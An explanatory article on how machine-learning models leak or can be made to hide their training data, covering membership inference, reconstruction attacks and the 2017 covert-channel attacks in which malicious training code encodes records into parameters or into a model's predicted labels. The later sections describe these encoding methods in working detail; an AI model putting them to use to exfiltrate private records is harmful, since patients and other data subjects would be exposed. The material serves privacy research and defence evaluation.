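# Training data memorised or hidden in machine-learning models, and whether defences such as MemGuard protect it

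## Training records, parameters and what it means for a model to leak

Machine-learning models retain some information about the individual examples they learn from. Researchers call this memorisation. A hospital may train a model on its patients' records and put the model online while keeping the records private. Someone who can only query the model may still be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was used to train it, and sometimes to recover part of that record. Memorisation can be a side effect of ordinary training, or someone can cause it deliberately by altering the training code so that the model contains a hidden copy of the data. Since 2017 researchers have built attacks that measure how much models leak, and defences against those attacks. MemGuard, one of the best-known defences, was published in 2019. It leaves the model unchanged and adds carefully chosen noise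 to its outputs. Much of the work since then has tested whether such defences still work against an attacker who knows about them.

### How a classifier learns from records

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign a record, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, one label from a fixed set. A classifier's parameters are the numbers that determine which output each input produces. A training procedure starts with arbitrary parameter values and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of training records whose correct labels the trainer already has.

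Suppose a classifier sorts patients with chest complaints into pneumonia, bronchitis and asthma. For one patient's record it first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit: 2.0 for pneumonia, 1.0 for bronchitis and 0.1 for asthma. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

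The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21, so the output is 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. This list of probabilities is the confidence vector. The predicted label is the one with the largest probability, here pneumonia.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and that measure is the loss. The most common choice for classification, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain, is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

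$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = -\log f_\theta(x)_y$$

Here $x$ is the record, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ the confidence vector. The loss is −log 0.66, or about 0.42, if the patient has pneumonia, and about 2.32 if the patient has asthma.

Gradient descent reduces the loss step by step. The gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, so the procedure takes a small random batch $B$ of training records, adds up their gradients and moves the other way:

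$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \sum_{k \in B} g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on record $k$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a constant that sets the size of the step. For example, suppose the three logits are the parameters and the patient has pneumonia. The gradient for each logit is its probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct label, which gives −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the logits move to 2.34, 0.76 and 0.00. The probability of pneumonia rises from 0.66 to 0.77 and the loss falls from 0.42 to 0.26.

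A real network has far more parameters, and training on every record adjusts the same ones, but the effect on each record is similar. After many passes over the same data, the model tends to make very confident predictions for its training records. Its confidence gets no such boost for a patient with similar symptoms whose record was left out of training. Most leaks start from this difference between records the model was trained on and records it wasn't.

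Accuracy is the share of records that receive the correct label. Training accuracy is the accuracy on the training records, and test accuracy is the accuracy on records from the same population that the trainer held back. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, define the difference, which is the generalisation gap, as

$$\text{acc}(\theta, D_{\text{train}}) - \text{acc}(\theta, D_{\text{test}})$$

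A model that labels 990 of 1,000 training records correctly and 850 of 1,000 held-back records has an accuracy gap of 14 percentage points. A model with a large gap is overfitted. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, call a model non-overfitted if its gap is no more than 10 points, and describe that limit as permissive. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 92% test accuracy but had a gap of 8 points, despite the usual precautions against overfitting.

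The gap is an average, though, so it can't show which records a model has stored. A model with a small gap may have memorised a few records in detail. Partly for this reason, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that memorisation and overfitting are distinct.

### What an attacker may want to know

A model can reveal information about people without leaking its training data. If a model has learned a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that correlation to a person with the trait, even if that person's record was not in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argue that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this, because a model that generalises is accurate about the whole population. They therefore ask only what the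 model reveals about its members (the records in its training set) beyond what it reveals about non-members from the same population.

They made membership inference the standard attack. The attacker already has a record and wants to find out whether it was in the training set. Other attackers start with less information and want the contents of the records. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and uses the model to fill in a missing field, such as a diagnosis. In reconstruction, or extraction, the attacker tries to recover whole records. In *SoK*, another survey, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) wrote these goals as formal games between an attacker and a trainer. They then worked out, for each pair of goals, whether protection against one guarantees protection against the other, and found that for some pairs it does not.

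Deliberately encoding training data in a model requires malicious code in the training process. Song and colleagues consider a supplier of training code who never sees the client's data. The client may run the code in a sealed environment with no network connection, then test the model and find it accurate. But the client eventually publishes the model or opens it to queries, and if the code has written training data into the parameters, the attacker can then try to recover that data from the model.

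Membership inference gets most of the attention, partly because it is the most modest goal an attacker could have. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, call it the most general form of data leakage. Extraction attacks also use it to separate real training records from plausible ones the model made up.

### What an attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters. Owners give this access when they publish a model and, as Salem and colleagues point out, when they install it on customers' devices. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The black-box Google and Amazon services that Shokri and colleagues attacked returned the full vector of confidence scores.

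Other services return only the predicted label. Salem and colleagues give some spam filters and auto-completion systems as examples. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) treats label-only access as the practical setting for large language models, where the attacker sees generated text without probabilities. Its attack tries to determine whether the training text included information about a named person. The attacker prompts the model with a few known clues about the person and compares the meanings of the answers.

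An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute its confidence scores, and one who has the scores can read off the label. So a defence that disguises the scores but leaves the labels unchanged does nothing against an attack that uses only labels.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge, whereas Salem and colleagues' definition of "white-box" requires only direct access to the model. In either case, the attacker often has something extra, typically data similar to the training set, that can be used to train shadow models (imitations of the target whose training records the attacker knows).

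The designer of an adaptive attack fully knows the defence and, as Aerni and colleagues require, adjusts the attack to it. Security testing lets the attacker move last because a real attacker can study a defence after the defender has committed to it, and only then choose a method.

### Counting right and wrong guesses

Carlini and colleagues describe the usual test as a game. The trainer flips a coin and, depending on the result, picks either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record, its correct label and access to the model, and guesses which it was. Over many rounds about half of the records are members. An invented attack on 2,000 records might do this:

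| | Attacker guesses "member" | Attacker guesses "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 620 | 380 |
| 1,000 non-members | 100 | 900 |

The attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses, (620 + 900) / 2,000 = 76%. Blind guessing would score 50%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, here 62%, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members, here 10%. Salem and colleagues prefer to measure advantage over blind guessing, which in this game is 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52, the same as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An advantage of 0 means the attacker did no better than blind guessing, and 1 means every guess was correct.

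Most attacks compute a score for each record and guess "member" when it passes a threshold. Adjusting the threshold lets the attacker trade the share of members identified against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. With a strict threshold, the same attack might identify only 50 members and wrongly flag one non-member. Its accuracy would fall to about 52%, which looks weak, but 50 of its 51 "member" guesses would be right. Researchers have argued at length about which of these figures papers should report.

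The half-and-half test also flatters the attacker, because outside the laboratory most candidates are non-members. If $p$ is the share of members among the candidates, the share of accusations that are correct, called precision, is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues use $p$ = 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. With the rates in the table, 1,000 candidates would then include 100 members, of whom the attack finds 62, and 900 non-members, of whom it accuses 90. Precision is 41%, so most of the accusations are false.

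### Why membership alone can do harm

Even someone who already holds a complete record can learn more by finding out that it was in a model's training set. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, perhaps to choose a drug dose. An attacker who learns that a patient's record is in that set learns that the patient has the disease, even if the attacker's copy of the record has no diagnosis in it.

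This worry came out of genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, started from a forensic problem: given a sample that contains DNA from many people, is one particular person's in it? They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At position $j$, let $Y_j$ be the share of one variant in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies. Let $M_j$ be its share in the mixture and $Pop_j$ its share in a reference population of similar ancestry. The statistic is

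$$D_j = |Y_j - Pop_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

$D_j$ is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose the variant makes up 30% of the copies in the reference population and the person carries two copies of it. If the person supplied about a seventieth of the DNA in the mixture, the variant's share there should be about 31%, and $D_j$ comes to 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01. Chance and measurement error easily produce a shift that small, so a single position can't show that the person contributed. But the method averages $D_j$ over $s$ positions and divides the average by its standard error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$. The result should stay near zero for someone outside the mixture, but for a contributor it grows with the number of positions. The microarrays of the time measured about 500,000 positions.

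Homer and colleagues tested this on DNA mixtures they had prepared themselves. In the pools of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, including people who had supplied between 0.1% and 0.25% of the DNA. Using 50,000 positions separated contributors from outsiders as well as using all of them. The errors came in mixtures of two people, where the contributors' relatives also tested as present, so a parent's genotype could be enough to place a child in a sample.

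The method needs only the variant frequencies of the mixture. Genetic studies of disease routinely published these frequencies for their patient groups because researchers assumed that pooling hid the individuals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by closing public access to the pooled figures. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collected reactions to the decision. One contributor, Martin Bobrow, accepted that an outsider could place a named person in a group of patients, but only in very special circumstances, since the outsider must first obtain that person's genotype. Another, Bruce Weir, reviewed two re-analyses. The first found that the test seldom identifies a non-participant as a participant but may miss many real participants, and that it is sensitive to how well the reference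 sample matches. The second, *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (Visscher and Hill), supplied some of the theory that the original paper lacked. Distinguishing participants from non-participants requires many positions in the genome, a small study or both.

In 2018 NIH reopened access to the pooled results of most of its studies. Green (2018) reported in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that NIH knew of no one who had used such results to match a person to a study, except researchers showing that it could be done. This is only partly reassuring, because an insurer or employer who did it would have no reason to report it.

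Shokri and colleagues regard membership inference against a model as essentially the same problem, with a model of unknown structure in place of the published frequencies. Jebreel and colleagues doubt that such inference threatens many people in practice. They argue that a training set is usually a sample, so several people in the wider population may fit whatever the attacker knows about the target, and the target can plausibly deny being the one in the training set. If the training set covers everybody, membership is no secret. This argument is good when the attacker knows only somebody's age and postcode, but much weaker when the attacker holds a record that nobody else shares, such as a genotype at half a million positions, and everyone in the training set has the same disease.

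## What classical models and neural networks were known to store by 2017

Some models leak training records because the records are part of the model. Others reduce the data to a short list of numbers, and in 2017 it was much less clear what anyone could recover from them.

### Models that contain their records

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier does no training in the usual sense. It keeps the whole training set, finds the k stored records closest to a new one and returns their most common label. The model is a description of the dataset, as Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) point out in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, and anyone who receives the model file also receives the training records.

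A support vector machine (SVM) keeps only some of them. It separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of $\theta \cdot x + b$. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training picks the one with the widest gap to the nearest records on either side. The solution always has the form

$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is a training record, $y_i$ its label and $\alpha_i$ a weight that is zero or positive. The weight is zero for every record beyond the edge of the gap. The records with positive weights are the support vectors.

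Suppose six patients each have two test results. The ill patients (+1) have (3, 3), (5, 2) and (4, 5), and the healthy ones (−1) have (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The widest gap separating the two groups lies between (3, 3) and (1, 1), and training gives $\theta$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $b$ = −2. These two points are the support vectors, and each has weight 0.25, since 0.25 × (3, 3) − 0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). A file that stores the model as this sum contains both of those patients' test results and none from the other four.

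With a straight boundary, the owner can do the addition and publish only $\theta$ and $b$. Those three numbers don't identify the two patients, because (4, 2) and (2, 0) would have produced the same values. A curved boundary replaces the product $\theta \cdot x$ with a weighted sum of similarities between $x$ and each support vector. That sum usually can't be reduced to a short list of numbers, so the support vectors have to be shipped with the model.

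Support vector machines (SVMs) can store many of their training examples. In *Truth Serum* (2022), SVMs were trained on 2,000 pictures from two classes of Fashion MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. They stored an average of 121 of the pictures with a straight boundary and 176 with a curved one. Adding 200 mislabelled pictures to the training set raised the number of genuine pictures stored to 512 and 642 respectively. An attacker who can contribute training data can therefore make the leak several times larger.

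All this requires the model file. Song and colleagues knew of no way to extract the stored records through queries alone. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) later gave one for a special case. If the owner deletes a record from a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker who queries it before and after can recover the deleted record completely, because the answers change only at points whose nearest neighbour was that record.

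### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each one the majority label of the training records that reached the same endpoint. The popular scikit-learn library also stores, at every question, how many training records of each class reached it. A random forest combines many such trees, each built with some randomness in which attributes its questions can use.

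In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues credit Gambs and colleagues with showing in 2012 that a single tree's structure determines the set of all training sets compatible with it. Combining information from several trees is harder, because the counts give how many records satisfy a condition but not which ones. Ferry and colleagues give a small example with four records, each with four yes-or-no attributes and a class. One tree shows that both class-0 records have "no" for the second and third attributes, and another shows that exactly one of the class-1 records has "yes" for the second. Their attack turns every such fact into a constraint and uses a solver to search for a dataset that satisfies all the constraints.

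They tested the attack on random samples of 100 records from three datasets: criminal records, census incomes and credit-card defaults. When every tree used all 100 records, the attack rebuilt the training set from the deepest forests without error. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver's average time ranged from about 100 seconds on the criminal records to about 200 seconds on the census data.

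Most software trains forests differently, often using bagging by default. Each tree gets its own random draw from the training set, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The attacker then has to guess how often each record went into each tree. The attack still recovered most of the data, but its error levelled off above zero however many trees the forest had. On the credit data with 100 deep trees, the solver found no solution within its five-hour limit in four runs out of five, and the reported average errors leave such runs out. The attack also depends on the stored counts, which an owner could delete before publishing the forest. I don't think "completely reveal" describes a bagged forest trained on a million people, although the solving time grew only about quadratically with the number of records.

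### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features plus a constant, the intercept. Logistic regression passes the same sum through $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to get a probability. With 20 measurements on each of 10,000 patients, either model reduces 200,000 numbers to 21. Song and colleagues wrote that logistic regression and deep neural networks were not known to leak any specific training information.

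This was reasonable for a single model and an attacker who knows nothing else. But *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) had already considered an attacker who sees several regressions computed on the same people and knows everything about them except one secret attribute. Each published regression gives linear equations that the secret values must approximately satisfy. With enough regressions, the attacker can solve for those values, even if the published parameters are slightly noisy.

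Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave the attacker much more, namely every training record but one. Training a linear regression to its optimum means that the gradients of all the records cancel:

$$\sum_i (\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i = 0$$

The terms add up to zero and the attacker can compute all but one, so the missing term equals minus the sum of the rest. Suppose a hospital fits a line that predicts days in hospital from the number of previous admissions. Three patients had 0, 1 and 2 admissions and stayed 0, 3 and 3 days, so the best line is 0.5 + 1.5 × admissions. An attacker who knows the line and the first two patients can work out the third patient's whole record. The line's errors (predicted minus actual days) on the first two patients are 0.5 and −1. The line has an intercept, so its errors add up to zero and the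 error on the third patient is 0.5. The errors multiplied by admissions also add up to zero. The known patients contribute −1, so the third contributes 1 and had 1 / 0.5 = 2 admissions. The line predicts 3.5 days for that patient, and subtracting the error gives the actual stay of 3 days.

The same calculation works for logistic regression, whether or not the model overfits. Balle and colleagues admit that such an attacker is unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops weaker ones.

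Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, found a more plausible route. Their attacker has no training records, only the parameters before and after the owner deletes one person at that person's request. If $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ are the two sets of parameters, then

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x$$

where $x$ is the deleted record, $\alpha$ is an unknown number and $C$ is a table of summed products of the features over the training set. In the hospital example, deleting the third patient changes the line to 3 × admissions, so the parameters differ by (0.5, −1.5). The rows of $C$ are (3, 3) and (3, 5), and the product is (−3, −6). The intercept counts as a feature that always equals 1, so dividing by −3 gives (1, 2): two admissions again. The attacker can estimate $C$ from public data about similar people.

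By contrast, Bertran and colleagues found that even the best membership inference attacks did little better than guessing against a single linear model that predicted income from US survey data. A single linear model seems to leak little about a person's record, but that record can become fully exposed when the person asks to have it removed. Even single models can sometimes leak records, however. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression on artificial data in which some groups had only one member. Using queries alone, they recovered many of those members' records by searching for inputs that the model assigned to the group with high probability.

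### Rebuilding images from a neural network

Software that trains a linear model by gradient descent from a starting point of zero ends up with a weighted sum of training records, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) note in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. It has simply added up the terms. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, exploited a similar fact about neural networks. Theorists had proved that, for certain networks with two classes, long training pushes the parameters towards a solution of the same widest-gap problem that defines an SVM. The parameters then satisfy

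$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output and $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ shows how that output changes with each parameter. For a linear model $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ is just $x_i$, and the formula becomes the SVM's. The attacker knows $\theta$ but not the images $x_i$ or their weights $\lambda_i$, so the attack starts from random images and adjusts them by gradient descent until the two sides nearly match.

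Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate vehicles from animals on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and another to separate odd from even handwritten digits on 500 MNIST images. Test accuracy was 77.6% for the first and 88.0% for the second. From each network they recovered dozens of training images, noisy but easy to recognise. They recovered only images at the edge of the gap, as the formula implies, because it gives all other images zero weight.

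Reconstruction depended heavily on the small training set. The vehicle network had about 4.1 million parameters, and its 500 training photographs contained about 1.5 million colour values, so there were more equations than unknowns. The full CIFAR-10 training set contains 154 million values, and reconstruction got worse as the training set grew. Haim and colleagues also chose their best results by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker couldn't do. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and other loss functions, but still used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

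Balle and colleagues also attacked neural networks, assuming an attacker who knew every training record but one. They trained thousands of imitation networks, each with a different final record, and used them to train another network to reconstruct the missing image from a network's parameters. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the closest image the attacker already had. The target networks' generalisation gap was about 5 points, so the attack worked without heavy overfitting. But it failed when the attacker did not know the random initial parameter values.

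### Fitting random labels

None of these attacks on networks existed in 2017. Researchers then had evidence about networks' capacity, most of it from Zhang and colleagues. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" throughout training. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can only get them right by memorising them.

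The experiments used CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in a thousand classes). The table gives accuracies, in percent, for training without regularisation, which is normally used to reduce overfitting.

| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
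| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on randomly labelled images. The networks reached almost perfect training accuracy without any adjustment to the training procedure, but their test accuracy was no better than blind guessing. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Regularisation mostly didn't prevent this. Inception v3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with two common regularisation methods switched on, but AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large parameters.

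They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels for $n$ records of $d$ features. The construction orders the records along some direction. For each record, one unit switches on just before it and sets its output without changing the outputs for earlier records. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, $2n + d$ is about 102,000, and the networks in the table had more than a million parameters.

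This result weakened the textbook explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that something limits them to simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the result as half of a puzzle, because a network limited in that way should have failed to fit the random labels.

The result is limited as evidence about privacy because it doesn't show that the network stored whole images. A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them come to roughly 21 kilobytes. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, or 6.6 megabytes at the usual precision, and the images take up 154 megabytes. The experiment proves that the network stored the 21 kilobytes of labels. It must also have kept enough about each image to tell it from the others, which may be far less than the full image. Brown and colleagues also distinguish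 memorising labels from memorising whole records.

### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data the way they learn noise. They trained a network for a single pass over the data, from 100 random starting points. It classified some real images correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time, while random images were all about equally hard. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be equally hard to learn, so the easy images suggest that it was using patterns they shared.

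They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-back data peaked before the network had fitted much of its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. So the network learned the regular patterns first and memorised the exceptions afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) observes that Arpit and colleagues had no rigorous explanation for the order of learning. Theory existed only for simplified linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations in the data first.

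Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks do not just memorise real data. This conclusion is well supported for most records but reveals little about the unusual ones. In a further test on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, they measured how strongly each training image affected the network's later loss. Nearly every image had a large effect with random data, but only a few did with real data. The test could not show whether the network had stored those few images or whether they were simply informative examples.

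In 2017 nobody knew how much ordinary training on correct labels stores about particular people. Zhang and colleagues claimed only that networks are "in principle rich enough to memorize the training data". A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, but it can rely on patterns when the labels are correct, so it could have capacity for thousands of records that ordinary training never uses. Anyone able to tamper with the training code could still use that capacity.

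## Hiding training data in parameters on purpose: the 2017 attacks and their successors

Song and colleagues built attacks that fill this spare capacity with training data. The attacker supplies the training code but never sees the client's data. In 2017, online marketplaces such as Algorithmia let customers run a stranger's training algorithm on their own data, and some academic designs isolated the algorithm so strictly that the trained model was its only output. Song and colleagues assume that this isolation works and that the platform erases everything except the model.

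Before releasing the model, the client measures its accuracy on held-back records and its generalisation gap, so the hidden data must not noticeably change either. Song and colleagues left the core training algorithm alone and changed smaller parts of the process, such as the penalty added to the loss or the step that creates extra training examples. These changes resemble common steps in legitimate training code.

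"Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much" (2017) compares its attacks with membership inference using a distinction from computer security. A side channel leaks information by accident, as when the time a program takes to reject a password shows how many characters were right. In a covert channel, someone inside the system deliberately sends information through a medium not meant for communication. Membership inference uses a side channel, because nobody designed the model to treat its training records differently. Malicious training code creates a covert channel, since its author can build a chosen encoding and secret key into the code and later use them to read the released model. These attacks can therefore recover whole documents and photographs, whereas membership inference answers one yes-or-no question about a record the attacker already has. They also require a much stronger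 assumption, that the attacker can first persuade somebody to run the code.

### Overwriting the low-order bits

The models in these experiments stored each parameter as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. The last digits barely affect predictions, so the simplest attack is to train the model normally and then overwrite the lowest $b$ bits of every parameter with secret data. A model with $\ell$ parameters can hold $\ell \times b$ bits of this data.

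Song and colleagues hid data in a CIFAR-10 network with about 460,000 parameters by overwriting the lowest 18 of the 23 bits that store each parameter's digits. This changed each parameter by at most about 3%, and accuracy on held-back images fell from 92.89% to 92.75%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attack used more than 20 bits per parameter. At 18 bits per parameter, the network could hold about 8.3 million bits of hidden data. A greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 8,192 bits (32 × 32 pixels of 8 bits each), so there was room for about 1,010 uncompressed photographs, or 2% of the training set.

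Linear text classifiers could store a much larger share of their training data. One of them sorted online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 categories. It used counts of 130,000 different words and had one weight per word and category, 2.6 million in all. At 22 bits each, the weights could hold about 57 million bits. Song and colleagues compressed and encrypted the posts, stored 70% of a training corpus of about 10,000 documents in the weights, and could recover these posts exactly. The logistic regression version lost 0.11 percentage points of accuracy and the SVM version gained 0.02, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

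If the low-order bits don't matter for accuracy, the client can easily destroy any data hidden in them by replacing them with random noise. The client doesn't need to detect the data first, which would be difficult if it were encrypted, because encrypted data looks random.

Ordinary processing now often has the same effect. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid photographs in the low-order bits of several image classifiers. They could not recover the photographs after quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer bits), pruning (deleting the smallest ones) or further training. Many language models use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has only seven digit bits. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, found that the low-order-bit method failed on one such model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

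### Penalties that shape the parameters

Training code often adds a penalty to the loss to discourage large parameters. A malicious penalty can instead pull the parameters towards the secret data while the model is learning its task. Song and colleagues tried two. One makes the parameters correlate with a list of secret values:

$$C(\theta, s) = -\lambda_c \cdot \frac{\left|\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar\theta)(s_i - \bar s)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

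Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $s_i$ is the secret value assigned to it (for example, the brightness of one pixel), and $\bar\theta$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. The fraction is the absolute correlation between the parameters and the secret values, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_c$ sets the penalty's weight. Training minimises the loss plus $C$, so it favours parameters that correlate strongly with the secret values.

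To decode an image, the attacker rescales the parameters to the range of pixel values. If four parameters are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest becomes 0 (black), the largest 255 (white) and the others 85 and 170. The formula does not distinguish positive from negative correlation, so some images come out as negatives, which are easy to invert.

Each parameter stores one pixel, so 460,000 parameters hold about 450 greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The copies were rough. When the penalty was strong enough to give recognisable images, Song and colleagues measured an average error of 29.9 per pixel on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the classifier lost 1.8 points of accuracy.

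For text, the attack assigned each word in the vocabulary its own list of 20 pseudorandom numbers, which the attacker can regenerate, and made the model's parameters correlate with the lists for the first 100 words of each document. An attacker could recover 94% of the words in the passages hidden in a logistic regression model trained on IMDB film reviews, and 98% of the decoded words were genuine. The attack lowered the model's accuracy by 1.15 percentage points.

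The other penalty stores one bit in the sign of each parameter:

$$P(\theta, s) = \frac{\lambda_s}{\ell} \sum_i \left|\max(0, -\theta_i s_i)\right|$$

The secret $s_i$ is now +1 or −1. If a parameter is 0.03 and its secret is +1, the signs agree and the parameter adds nothing to the penalty. If its secret is −1, the parameter adds an amount proportional to 0.03, and training pushes it down until it crosses zero. The attacker then reads the secrets from the signs of the parameters.

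At one bit per parameter, the CIFAR-10 network's 460,000 parameters can hold 56 greyscale photographs of 8,192 bits each. These copies had an average pixel error of 3.5, much lower than that of the correlated copies, and hiding them reduced the network's accuracy by 0.58 points.

Mistakes do more damage to text. Song and colleagues gave each word a 17-bit number, so a single wrong sign produces a different word. If 98% of the signs are right, only about 71% of the words are decoded correctly (0.98 to the power of 17). In the experiments, between 56% and 76% of the decoded words appeared in the original documents. Song and colleagues suggested error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a decoder can repair mistakes, but did not try them.

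Randomising the low-order bits of the parameters does not defend against either penalty, because it leaves the signs and most of each value intact. But both penalties change how the parameters are distributed. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without them, the parameters formed a bell curve around zero. The correlation penalty produced a very different shape, and the sign penalty bunched the parameters closer to zero. A client could look for such anomalies, but would need to know what distribution to expect from a model trained for that task without the penalties. The sign penalty is especially easy to miss, because a common and harmless penalty on the size of parameters also bunches them near zero.

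### Capacity abuse: hiding data in the answers

The attacks above require the model file, but capacity abuse requires only that the attacker can submit inputs and see the predicted labels. The malicious code creates synthetic training inputs whose labels encode the secret, and adds them to the real training set. Since networks can memorise random labels, the model learns the synthetic labels alongside its real task during normal training. The attacker later regenerates the same synthetic inputs, submits them and reads the secret from the predicted labels.

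Suppose a model classifies faces as male or female, and the attacker wants to recover a pixel whose brightness is 183. To save space, the code divides the 256 brightness values into 16 levels, and 183 falls in level 11, which is 1011 in binary. The code creates four synthetic images, each black except for one pixel, and labels them male, female, male, male, where male stands for 1 and female for 0. After training, the attacker queries the model with these four images, reads 1011 from the predicted labels, and learns that the brightness was between 176 and 191.

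A model with $c$ classes leaks at most $\log_2 c$ bits per query, rounded down. The gender classifier in the experiments used faces from the FaceScrub dataset, shrunk to 50 × 50 greyscale pixels. At 4 bits per pixel, one face took 2,500 × 4 = 10,000 synthetic images. With 170,000 of them, Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from a model that outputs only "male" or "female". Accuracy fell by 0.5 points from 97.44%. The average pixel error was 11.4, and the faces were recognisable.

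The table compares the four methods on this classifier and the CIFAR-10 network, using the stronger setting that Song and colleagues report for each. The accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10: hidden data | Pixel error | Accuracy change | Gender classifier: hidden data | Pixel error | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 8.3 million bits | 0 | −0.14 | 9.2 million bits | 0 | −0.11 |
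| Correlation penalty | 455 images | 29.9 | −1.80 | 200 images | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Sign penalty | 56 images | 3.5 | −0.58 | 25 images | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Capacity abuse | 50 images | 8.1 | −1.41 | 17 images | 11.4 | −0.50 |

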